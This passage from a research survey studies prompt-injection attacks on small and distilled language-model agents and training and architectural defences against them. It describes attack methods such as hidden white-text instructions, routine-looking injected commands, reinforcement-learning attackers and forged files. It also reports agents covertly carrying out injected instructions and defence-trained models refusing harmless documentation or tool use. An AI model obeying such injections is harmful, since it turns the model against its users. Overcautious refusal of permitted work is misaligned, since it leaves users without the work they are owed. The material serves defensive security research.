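Haiku did well again, but its low rate came with a large loss of utility, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the user's work would often have succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 3.2%, but INFUSE warns against treating this as resistance because many of Sonnet's runs stopped early when they reached a spending limit.

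#### Whether GPT-5-Nano was simply too weak

GPT-5-Nano completes fewer of its users' tasks than GPT-5, so it may also fail at more of the attacker's tasks. By a rough estimate, this could explain only part of its lower attack success rate. Under attack, Nano completed 63.3% of user tasks and GPT-5 completed 94.3%, a ratio of 0.67. If Nano adopted injections as often as GPT-5 but carried them out only 0.67 times as often, its attack success rate would be 17.7%, but the actual rate was 8.4%.

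The stricter measures give a similar result. On the benchmark's automatic tests, Nano passed 28.9% of user tasks under attack and GPT-5 passed 61.7%. GPT-5's rate of traces was 25.8%, so if the rate fell in proportion to tasks passed, Nano's would be 12.1%. The program found traces in 5.6% of Nano's runs. Lower capability could therefore explain much of the difference, but on either measure Nano's rate was less than half of what lower capability alone predicts.

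Even this correction probably attributes too much of the resistance to incapacity. Many of the attacks need only one simple command, such as one that gives every user permission to change a project's files. A model that can't finish a long software task could still run such a command. The judge's measure also counts attacks that the agent began but never finished, so it should depend less on the agent's ability to complete them.

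Another possible reason is that Nano saw fewer of the injections, since an agent that opens fewer files is less likely to read the one with the planted instruction. Models that took more steps on clean tasks tended to have higher attack rates (a correlation of about 0.50). But within a single model, longer runs were not more likely to end in compromise, and the analysis left out GPT-5, so the INFUSE team doesn't claim that longer runs cause higher attack rates.

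GPT-5's records suggest that it handled what it read differently, often treating an injected instruction as a legitimate preliminary step and carrying it out alongside the user's request. This fits its utility score. It completed nearly all of its users' tasks even under attack, so a user who checked only the finished work would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

#### Why b3 ranks the same two models the other way round

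In b3, GPT-5-Nano was more vulnerable than GPT-5, scoring 0.38 against 0.28. b3 and INFUSE differ in ways that could reverse the order of the two models. Every model in b3 sees the attack, so Nano can't score better by failing to find it. The b3 attacks are also the strongest of nearly 200,000 that people refined while playing a game, while INFUSE uses 56 fixed texts that often look like routine steps in a software project. A thorough agent might follow such steps as part of the job. GPT-5 would then follow routine-looking injections more often than Nano, even though it resists obvious manipulation better.

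The software around the model also affects how often injections succeed. INFUSE repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, with the same models and tasks. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Against GPT-5-Nano, four of 43 did. INFUSE did not repeat the test with GPT-5, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 would still be more vulnerable than GPT-5-Nano inside a commercial product.

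The judge is another source of error. In a sample of runs that three people also reviewed, it missed 24 of the 60 compromises they found. The sample was chosen to include many difficult cases, so the judge's usual miss rate may be lower. These errors would change the order of Nano and GPT-5 only if the judge missed far more of Nano's compromises than GPT-5's.

### Size within open model families

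Open models allow a better test of size, because their developers publish the number of parameters. INFUSE includes seven:

| Model | Runs | Influenced by the injection (%) | Traces found (%) | User tasks completed, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,962 | 29.9 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,850 | 22.0 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,977 | 18.7 | 11.8 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,622 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 72.5 |
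| Qwen3 4B | 814 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,960 | 20.9 | 14.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,691 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 67.5 |

In the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model was more capable and followed fewer injections. A lack of capability can't explain this, because it would have made the smaller models look safer. The order is reversed among the Qwen models, but Qwen3 4B belongs to a newer generation than the other two, so the comparison reflects both size and whatever Alibaba changed between generations.

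The small models more often started an attack without finishing it. For Llama 3.2 3B, the program found traces about half as often as the judge found influence, compared with about 70% as often for Gemma 3 27B and the two larger Qwen models. The 3B model was the third most vulnerable of the benchmark's 19 models when ranked by influence, but seventh when ranked by traces. The two measures don't count exactly the same runs, since an agent can leave a matching trace by accident, but the pattern is consistent with weak execution hiding some of the small models' vulnerability.

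The injection also influenced Llama 3.2 3B more often (29.9% of runs) than the model completed the user's task (13.8%).

The models did not all run the same mix of tasks, which could shift these figures by several points. Average attack rates ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on a technical-writing task. Qwen3 4B also had fewer than half as many runs as most of the other models. INFUSE also compared two Llama models on the same 400 combinations of attack and task. The rate was 25.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. The confidence intervals overlap, so the larger model was no more resistant despite having almost nine times as many parameters.

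A model's place in any of these rankings can change completely depending on the attack. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, hid instructions on a web page in white text. Grok 4 sent company secrets to the attacker in 72.4% of trials, and GPT-5-Nano did so in none. In b3, however, Grok 4 was much more secure than GPT-5-Nano, with a score of 0.20.

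### Models known to be distilled

Most closed small-tier models are not known to be distilled, so the results for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano are not evidence about distillation.

The two Llama models in INFUSE are more informative because Llama 3.1 8B was one of the two teachers of Llama 3.2 3B, although INFUSE does not discuss them as teacher and student. The student followed injections in 29.9% of runs and the teacher in 22.0%. With nearly 2,000 runs for each model, this 7.9-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in completed attacks, as measured by traces, was only 2.3 points.

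Of the three comparisons, this is the clearest case where a distilled model is easier to hijack than its teacher. It doesn't show that distillation was the cause, because the student also has less than half as many parameters and Meta post-trained it separately after distillation. The result also depends on a model that few developers would choose for this work, since Llama 3.2 3B failed more than 80% of the tasks even without an attack.

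Google distilled both the 12B and the 27B Gemma models, so the five-point gap between them must come from size or some other part of their training.

Qwen3 4B had the lowest attack rate of the seven open models. It followed injections less than half as often as Llama 3.1 8B and completed more of its users' tasks. Alibaba distilled the original Qwen3 4B from a larger model, but INFUSE tested a July 2025 update, which may have been trained differently. If the update kept what the original had learned, these results are for a distilled model.

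On AgentDojo, however, the self-reflection study described earlier found that attacks succeeded more than twice as often against the distilled Qwen3-8B as against Llama 3.1 8B, before any training against injections. Llama may have done better partly because it was too weak to carry out some of the attacks, given its low utility on AgentDojo. Attacks in AgentDojo often require several correct tool calls, while many in INFUSE need a single command, so a weak agent would be more likely to fail at an attack in AgentDojo.

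## Training safety into small models

Developers can further train a distilled model that refuses too little or follows planted instructions too readily. The two problems need different training examples, and either kind of training can damage the model's other abilities.

### Adding safety data

The simplest way to restore lost refusals is to add harmful prompts with safe answers to the student's training data. This worked for the R1 students, but o1-mini's answers to harmful prompts made two of its three students less safe, so developers can't assume that safety data will help.

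Training on preference data can also make a model less safe. As a baseline for its own method, *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models on an equal mix of safety and helpfulness preferences. The average attack success rate (ASR) over seven sets of harmful requests fell from 2.87% to 1.70% for Qwen3-4B and from 5.26% to 4.42% for Llama-3.2-3B, but it rose from 4.59% to 8.89% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.75% to 15.76% for Llama-3-8B. All four models also lost 13 to 37 points on AlpacaEval, a test of how well they follow ordinary instructions. These models already had refusal training, so the new data may have taught them worse answers than they would have given without it.

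### Refusals from a safety-pretrained teacher

Shang and colleagues also tried to pass on the durable refusals of the safety-pretrained model described earlier, SafeLM-1.7B. They distilled it into SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size with ordinary pre-training, in four steps:

1. The student writes responses to prompts from the teacher's safety data, which consists of risky web pages rewritten as safe text, refusal dialogues and educational articles.
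2. The teacher computes its own probabilities at each position of those responses.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reverse KL, counting only the tokens that the student considers most likely.
4. The student then goes through ordinary safety post-training, as do the models it is compared with.

To test how well the refusals lasted, the team fine-tuned the finished models on grade-school mathematics. The distilled student's average attack success rate rose by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points for a SmolLM2 that had received only the post-training. The student also kept most of its general ability, averaging 48.20% on three capability benchmarks, while the teacher averaged 27.42%.

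The same 1.7B teacher also made Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B safer. These models split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the team first had to align the two vocabularies. The teacher was smaller and less capable than these students, but they did not take on its poor general performance. This is good evidence that distillation can transfer safety behaviour when the developer chooses prompts that bring it out.

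Shang and colleagues conclude that the method needs both a safety-pretrained teacher and text written by the student. The need for student-written text is less certain, because their comparison run on teacher-written text also used forward KL instead of reverse KL, and either change could explain its weaker result. Piskorz and colleagues found that forgetting was similar whichever model wrote the text.

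### A teacher steered towards refusal

Few developers have a safety-pretrained teacher. SafeSteer avoids the need for one by making a teacher out of the model itself:

1. The developer runs the model on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and compares its internal states to find a refusal direction. Adding this direction at one layer, at every token, produces a steered copy that refuses harmful and harmless requests alike.
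2. The steered copy responds to harmless instructions. At each position, the developer notes which tokens the steering has made much more likely than in the original model. The 50 tokens that appear most often on these lists become the "safety tokens".
3. The student, which starts as another copy of the original, writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful instructions. Training moves its probabilities towards those of the steered copy, but only for the 50 safety tokens.

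If $W$ is the set of safety tokens, the loss at each position is

$$\sum_{v\in W} p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

This is the reverse KL summed over only the safety tokens. The idea is that refusing depends on a few tokens that matter little for other tasks, so training can adjust only those. The shortened sum is no longer a true divergence. Taken literally, it reaches its minimum when each safety token has about 37% of the teacher's probability. Training toward that minimum would still make refusal much more likely in a model that had almost stopped refusing.

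The results below are for the seven sets of harmful requests and for five capability benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and code.

| Model | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 | 4.06 | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 0.91 | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 | 1.48 | 68.90 | 69.17 |
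| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 | 3.54 | 63.64 | 63.18 |

Capability barely changed, but the safety gain was large only for the Qwen models. (The seven individual scores for Qwen2.5-7B after training average 1.60%, slightly above the reported 1.48%.) Li and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for the Llama models, which might explain their smaller safety gain. Another method, BFPO, did better on Llama-3-8B, lowering its ASR to 2.49% with a similar loss of capability, but it needed far more data.

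A student could also learn to refuse too often from a teacher that refuses everything. AlpacaEval scores fell in all four models, but only by 0.9 to 2.0 points, so the students can't have refused many ordinary requests. The small drop is little evidence of how they treat harmless requests that look dangerous.

All four models could already refuse well. A distilled student that has lost its refusals would be a harder case, because SafeSteer relies on the model's refusal direction, and Budathoki and colleagues found in Gemma that distillation can weaken it. A developer who has kept the student's starting checkpoint could try taking the direction from that checkpoint.

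### The cost of training against injections

Training a model to ignore planted instructions is riskier for an agent, because injections arrive through the same channel as information it needs. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) used the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo to measure the damage this training did to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had been trained with StruQ, SecAlign or Meta-SecAlign, three of the methods described earlier.

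| Model | Training | Valid first action (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9 | 50.5 |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 |

Models trained with StruQ mostly produced malformed tool calls, and those trained with SecAlign mostly refused to use the tools at all. The agent then tried again, often failed in the same way, and ran out of steps. With SecAlign, Mistral reached the ten-step limit on 99% of the tasks.

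The completion figures probably overstate the agents' success. In every row, completed tasks and timeouts add up to 100%, which suggests that an agent got credit for any task it declared finished within ten steps, even if the result was wrong. In another team's test, an undefended Llama 3.1 8B solved only 40.21% of the same tasks. The malformed and refused first actions are firmer evidence of damage, because they don't depend on how anyone judged the final result.

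Li and Zhao also conclude that this training fails against sophisticated attacks. They gave the models 289 adversarial prompts and counted refusals. Llama 3 8B refused 82.7% before training, 37.4% after StruQ and 26.7% after SecAlign. But both methods teach a model to ignore the injection and continue the user's task, which this test counts as a failure. Some of the prompts were closer to jailbreaks, such as a request for harmful material under the pretext of writing fiction. The results show that the models refused less often after training, but not that they became easier to hijack.

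The test on harmless text is more convincing. After StruQ training, Llama 3 8B refused 70.5% of 61 passages of technical documentation that used security terms. Before the training, it refused none of them. This supports the explanation that the models had learned to react to suspicious words.

### Learning to act as if the injection were absent

If defence training teaches a model to distrust everything its tools return, one remedy is to train it to respond as it would have without the injection. *RAISED* introduces a two-stage method for this.

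In the first stage, a frozen copy of the model produces the training data. It generates a small working environment with tools, a user request and a program that checks whether the request is fulfilled. The prompts steer it towards tasks that require acting on legitimate guidance from a tool, such as a message about how to recover from a failed step. The model then solves the task, and the team stores its probabilities for each token it wrote. Finally, the model writes injections for some of the tool results without seeing the user's request.

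In the second stage, a trainable copy (the student) sees the same recordings, sometimes with the injections added. Let $q_i$ be the frozen model's stored distribution at position $i$, $h_i$ the clean history before that position and $\tilde h_i$ the same history with injections. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_S(\cdot\mid h'_i)\big)\Big],\qquad h'_i\in\{h_i,\tilde h_i\}$$

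Suppose the clean recording shows an assistant reading ten emails and writing a summary that mentions a deadline. The student is trained on the same inbox with an injected instruction added, telling it to hide the deadline message, but the target is still the original summary. When the inbox is clean, the same loss keeps the student close to its old behaviour. The clean trajectories discussed earlier include no examples with injected instructions, and many injection defences leave out the clean examples that preserve the student's old behaviour.

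The training objective seems to affect how much a model's ordinary answers change. *RAISED* trained Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 attacked trajectories with three different objectives, then measured how far its answers to 500 ordinary questions had moved from the original model's. The KL divergence after self-distillation was 0.0010, about 30 times lower than after preference training and 44 to 55 times lower than after supervised fine-tuning.

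The main comparison was with SecAlign++, the training recipe behind Meta-SecAlign. The table gives results on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which tool results often contain instructions that the agent must follow. Gemma-4-12B counts as small here. Nemotron has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token.

| Model | Training | AgentDojo utility, no attack (%) | AgentDojo utility, under attack (%) | AgentDojo ASR (%) | AgentDyn utility, no attack (%) | AgentDyn ASR (%) |
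|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| | SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| | RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron | None | 48.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 17.6 |
| | SecAlign++ | 50.2 | 47.7 | 4.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 |
| | RAISED | 50.2 | 46.4 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 1.9 |

SecAlign++ and RAISED both stopped nearly all attacks on Gemma, but SecAlign++ lowered utility by 7 points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn, while RAISED lowered it by less than 2 points on either. The larger drop on AgentDyn would be expected if SecAlign++ had made the model less likely to act on legitimate guidance. RAISED also kept Gemma's scores on general knowledge, mathematics and code close to those of the original model.

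All of these attacks used fixed text that was not tailored to the model being tested. Results from a related method, *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), show that such attacks can be misleading. *SecOPD* had the student answer an input that contained an injection. The original model, given the same input without the injection, scored each token of that answer. Tokens that continued the user's task scored well and tokens that followed the injection scored badly, even when one answer contained both.

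They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended version of Qwen3.6-27B and gave each attacker ten attempts per example. On ordinary text tasks, the attackers succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, almost as often as against the undefended model (97.9%), but only 9.0% of the time against SecOPD. The two defences had looked similar under fixed attacks on AgentDojo, with attack success rates of 5.5% and 4.7%. This is better evidence than Li and Zhao's that older training fails against capable attackers. RAISED's rates of about 1% therefore don't show how well it would resist an attacker who adapts.

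### Larger and more varied sets of attacks

How well defence training works also depends on the attacks in the training data. Developers increasingly train an attacker model by reinforcement learning, keep every injection that works and train the agent on those injections. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training data.

He and colleagues ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against an undefended Qwen3-4B on 560 combinations of user task and attacker task. They then trained the model on each resulting collection of attacks with reinforcement learning and tested it on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three new attacks. One was a fixed text, and the other two revised their injections over about 250 attempts per task. The last column gives the result for the most successful of the three attacks, and the last row is for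 their own attacker.

| Attacker | Training tasks broken (%) | Injections collected | Test tasks still hijacked (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.39 | 4,282 | 11 |
| PISmith | 68.75 | 7,132 | 19 |
| PIPETTE | 70.54 | 8,299 | 8 |

PISmith's attacks succeeded on twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer's, but the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack. The team chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the figures describe tasks known to be vulnerable, not the average task.

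The evidence that a larger collection can be worse is limited. A difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be due to chance. He and colleagues found the same order in two of three further comparisons, but by small margins. For Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were 11 against 10 with reinforcement learning and 8 against 6 with supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning, PISmith's collection did better, 5 against 6. A safer conclusion is that PISmith's extra attacks brought no clear benefit.

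He and colleagues attribute this to repetition. An attacker that earns a reward for every success can find one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and reuse it everywhere. Both published attackers have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording, so a rephrased version of the same trick counts as new. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers ask a vendor how many distinct techniques its testing covered, not just how many attacks succeeded.

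PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for new techniques. A language model describes how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The software condenses these descriptions into 32 basic strategies. A second language model then judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the known strategies explain a new injection. If this score is $E$, and $s$ is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the extra reward is

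$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1-E)$$

A successful attack that uses a familiar strategy earns almost no extra reward, whatever its wording. The software rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon counts as familiar.

Models trained on this collection were the hardest to hijack in all four comparisons. However, the collection was both the largest and the most varied, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of variety. Nobody has compared the judge's scores with human ratings.

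#### Training the defender

The other half of PIPETTE trains the agent. The agent first learns to write out two checks before each action: whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect the task, and whether every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's.

A single reward for a whole task gives no information about which step went wrong. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up early gets the same zero as one that obeys it. PIPETTE therefore adds a score for each token $y_n$. The model recomputes the token's probability twice, once with a hidden note to ignore the injection ($z^+$) and once with a note to follow it ($z^-$):

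$$r(y_n) = \log\frac{p(y_n\mid h, z^+, y_{<n})}{p(y_n\mid h, z^-, y_{<n})}$$

Here $h$ is the history, including the injection. The score is positive for tokens that the model would be more likely to write if it were told which text to ignore. The notes exist only during training, when the developer knows where the injection is.

The next table compares each model before and after PIPETTE. The second column averages the results of five fixed attacks over 420 combinations of AgentDojo tasks. The third column gives the results of the stronger of the two adaptive searches on the 40 weak spots.

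| Model | ASR, fixed attacks (%) | ASR, adaptive search (%) | Utility, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.29 → 0.48 | not reported | 61.86 → 64.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.48 → 0.43 | 17.5 → 2.5 | 40.21 → 41.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.29 → 2.24 | 92.5 → 10.0 | 50.52 → 49.48 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.71 → 0.48 | 70.0 → 5.0 | 93.81 → 92.78 |

The two small models also finished more of their users' tasks under fixed attacks than before. Utility rose from 44.48% to 57.86% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.05% to 39.05% for Llama. The checks added little run time. For Qwen3-4B, the average time per task changed by between −0.5 and +0.6 seconds, depending on the type of task.

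The only evidence from adaptive attacks on small models is for Llama 3.1 8B, where hijacked tasks fell from seven to one. Llama may have started low partly because it couldn't carry out the attacks, since it completes only 40% of its users' tasks. The results for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-27B are more impressive because attackers hijacked those models so often beforehand. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b on the instruction hierarchy, but the attack search still hijacked it on 37 of 40 tasks.

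The attackers were also fairly weak. Both searches used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the injections, and its prompts contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. An attacker who knew about the two checks could try to make an injected action look like part of what the user had authorised. He and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often.

### Whether the newer methods avoid the cost

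He and colleagues confirmed that defence training can badly damage a small agent, this time properly checking whether it did the task. Llama 3.1 8B's utility without attacks fell from 40.21% to 15.46% when they fine-tuned it on the RL-Hammer collection, and to 29.90% with Meta-SecAlign. Li and Zhao had found almost no loss from Meta-SecAlign, but they compared it with the older Llama 3 8B and seem to have counted any task the agent declared finished as completed.

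PIPETTE and RAISED avoid most of this loss in performance. After PIPETTE, Llama solved one more of the 97 tasks than before, and Qwen3-4B solved three more. These gains are too small to show that the training improved the agents, but they rule out damage on the scale Li and Zhao described. Training can therefore make a model resistant without such a loss, which comes from particular methods.

It is less clear which change made the difference. The damaging fine-tuning also used the model's own behaviour on clean inputs as its target and included clean tasks to preserve utility. But it trained the model to copy recorded tokens, whereas RAISED matches full probabilities and PIPETTE gives feedback on what the model itself writes. The drift measurements in Gemma suggest that copying tokens moves a model much further from its original behaviour. In PIPETTE's ablation on Qwen3-4B, adding the token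 scores raised utility from 60.82% to 64.95%, a gain of four tasks.

Developers may also underestimate how much their own methods reduce utility. Peng and colleagues reported that SecOPD lowered the AgentDojo utility of Qwen3.6-27B from 92.8% to 90.7%. When He and colleagues tested the released model, they measured a drop from 93.81% to 84.54%. They were evaluating a competing method, and small differences in setup could have put it at a disadvantage, but the gap is a reason to wait for outside tests of RAISED and PIPETTE too.

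The answer to Li and Zhao's security claim is more tentative. On the 40 weak spots, the stronger search hijacked Llama on five tasks after Meta-SecAlign and on one after PIPETTE. On Qwen3.6-27B, it succeeded on 12 tasks after SecOPD and two after PIPETTE. Newer training makes attacks harder, but an attacker who can send many emails can still get through at a success rate of 5% or 10%.

He and colleagues did not test whether PIPETTE changed how often the models refuse harmful requests from users. SafeSteer's safety tests contain only harmful requests and no injections. A developer who wants protection against both would have to combine two methods and check that the second doesn't undo the first.

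### Whether a resistant teacher passes on its resistance

Distilling from a teacher that already ignores injected instructions might make the student resist them too, without separate training against them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general possibility that a student can inherit part of a robust teacher's stability when inputs change, and treats additional training on attacked inputs as a separate technique. No published study appears to have tested whether a student inherits resistance to injections this way.

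The methods above don't test whether a small model can learn resistance to injections from a resistant teacher, because their teachers have no special resistance. In RAISED and SecOPD, the teacher is the undefended model, which behaves safely only because it never sees the injection. In PIPETTE, a hidden note tells the teacher what to ignore. The self-reflection study described earlier comes closer, because its small students learned from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the team had asked Claude to point out the injections, so Claude's own ability to ignore them may not have mattered.

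SafeLM's durable refusals transferred to other models when the student wrote responses to safety prompts and the teacher corrected them token by token. Resistance to injected instructions is only partly analogous to refusal, but if it works the same way, it should transfer when the distillation data includes tool results that contain injections, preferably with the teacher's probabilities.

Researchers could test this with the defended Qwen3.6-27B that Peng and colleagues released. They would distill it and the original Qwen3.6-27B into copies of the same small model, once on clean trajectories and once on attacked ones. They would then compare the four students on attacks that all of them can carry out. The two teachers have fairly similar abilities, so a difference between their students would suggest that the teacher's resistance to attacks affected them.

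A developer may not need a teacher that resists injections. RAISED's approach should also work with a larger teacher that is given only the clean version of each task, while the small student is given the version with the injection. The student could then learn the teacher's skills and learn to resist injections in the same round of training, although nobody seems to have tried this with a separate teacher.

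## Effects on the whole agent, and limits enforced outside the model

Training can teach a small model to ignore most injections, but a few will still succeed. Their effects depend on the rest of the agent.

Bazinska and colleagues treat a complicated attack as a chain of model calls, each of which the attacker has to influence. To steal the user's bank statement, for example, the attacker must get the backbone to search for the document in one call and email it in another. The surrounding software can break the chain by restricting what the agent may do at each point. If the email tool can send only to the user's own address, this attack fails whatever the backbone does.

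A developer can therefore limit the harm from injected instructions without changing the model, either by giving it a role in which a successful injection can affect little, or by having ordinary code check its actions.

### Three positions for a small model

The email assistant described so far runs on the small model alone, so an instruction injected into any message can affect how it uses any of its tools.

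A developer can instead use the small model as a reader that summarises untrusted text for a larger model, which plans the work. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an independent analysis of Anthropic's coding agent, reports that the agent's web-fetch tool passed each page to the small-tier model Haiku 3.5 and returned only Haiku's answer to the main model. A reader without tools can only produce text, but that text can still pass an attacker's instruction or a false statement to the planner.

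In the third position, the small model is a worker that carries out the planner's instructions. *Delegent* (2026) describes a system in which an expensive model writes a brief and small models do the subtasks that need many tool calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sub-agent in Claude Code works in a separate context and returns its result to the main conversation. Because a worker reads files and web pages and has its own tools, an injection can cause a harmful action before the worker returns anything to the planner.

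| Position | Where an injection enters | What it can reach directly | What it can reach through the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole backbone | Any tool result | Every tool the agent has | No separate planner |
| Reader | The text it summarises | Its own summary | The planner's tools and the final answer |
| Worker | Tool results from its subtask | The worker's own tools | The planner's tools and the final answer |

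Using the weaker model as the reader exposes it to all the untrusted text, although this position looks the safest. How much protection this arrangement gives depends on what the reader may pass back. *ORBIT* (2026) tests one defence in which the reader's summary replaces the original text. This defence still relies on the reader to resist the injection, because it uses a fixed prompt to tell the reader to ignore instructions and leave out anything that resembles one.

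The dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, can be stricter. In an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), the reader model finds an email address and the software stores it under a placeholder name. The planner can pass the placeholder to a tool but never receives the address itself, so instructions in the untrusted text can't reach the planner. The drawback is that the planner can't adapt its plan to what the text contains.

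### A strong planner with a weaker reader

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) used two commercial coding agents to test whether a strong planner would catch what a weak reader missed. In Claude Code, the planner was Opus 5 and the reader was Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's Codex, the planner was GPT-5.6-sol and the reader was the weaker GPT-5.6-terra.

The agents answered questions about 180 fictional facts, such as who designed a device, by searching a folder of files. One genuine file gave the right answer, and forged files supported a wrong one. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. In the annotation attack, the forgery was a note in which a senior archivist claimed people had misread the record. The combined attack added a false correction notice and several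 later sources that repeated the error.

The table gives the number of facts, out of 180, for which the forgery produced a wrong answer.

| Agent and attack | Planner reads the files itself | Weaker model works alone | Planner relies on the weaker reader | Planner relies on an equally strong reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
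| Codex, annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong reader caused almost no errors, so the reader's weakness mattered more than the delegation. One likely reason is that the weaker reader often left the clues out of its reports. In the combined attack, Opus noted the forgery's missing provenance in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but Haiku mentioned it in only 96 of its 180 reports. Opus gave the wrong answer after 21 of those 96 reports (22%) and after 54 of the other 84 (64%). The annotation attack did not show this pattern, so missing clues are at best part of the explanation.

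Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, but their results don't fully support this. In the combined attack, Claude Code made far fewer errors than Haiku did alone. A strong planner is not always a safe baseline either. When the forgery was a simple correction notice, GPT-5.6-sol read the files itself and gave the wrong answer for 172 of the 180 facts.

The results show that a weak reader can mislead a strong planner with false information, but not that such a reader lets an attacker use the planner's tools. When the forged file contained an explicit instruction to the reader, the agents resisted it in every setting tested. None of the readers is known to have 12 billion parameters or fewer.

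Simple precautions reduced errors in a smaller test with 40 facts. Errors fell from 15 to 3 when a verifier required the reader to quote the original record, to 1 when the verifier only had a warning that the files might be unreliable, and to zero when the planner had to read the record itself. Having the planner read the record gives up some of the savings from using a cheap reader.

A developer can't predict such results from tests of each model alone. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) ran similar data-theft attacks on four arrangements, from a single database agent to a planner with several sub-agents. GPT-4.1-mini was vulnerable in all four, but most other models were vulnerable in only some.

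### The chance of at least one success

An agent that reads email all day gives an attacker many chances. If each injected document has the same probability $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

In the public competition described earlier, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 injected documents succeeds is 22% with Opus and 48% with Haiku. That chance passes 50% after 139 documents with Opus and 53 with Haiku. A persistent attacker needs more attempts against the stronger model but still has a good chance of succeeding.

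Those rates leave out many harmful actions that the agent did not hide from the user. The estimated rates for all harmful actions are 2.1% and 3.1%, which raise the probabilities over 50 documents to 65% and 79%.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. Suppose one attack text in 200 always works on a model and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.5%, and an attacker who sends 50 different texts has about a 22% chance of success. If the attacker sends the same text 50 times, the chance is still 0.5%.

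The agent's task matters in a similar way. Dziemian and colleagues found successful attacks on Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, the success rate would have been about 1.4% in those scenarios and zero in the others. An agent that always did the same kind of work would then face a 51% risk over 50 documents if its work matched one of the 13 scenarios, and no risk if it matched one of the others. The average over all scenarios would be 18%, below the 22% from the simple formula.

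An attacker who learns from failure has better odds than the formula suggests. In *IterInject* (2026), nearly all the successful injections worked only after a program had revised them in response to earlier failures. But this kind of revision requires some feedback, and an attacker who sends an injection by email may never find out what the recipient's agent did with it.

$n$ counts only the injected documents the agent reads. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web and found injections on roughly one page in 100,000, so an agent browsing at random would rarely encounter 50 of them. But an attacker who knows the user's email address can send 50 injected emails in an afternoon.

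### Websites that ask agents to pay

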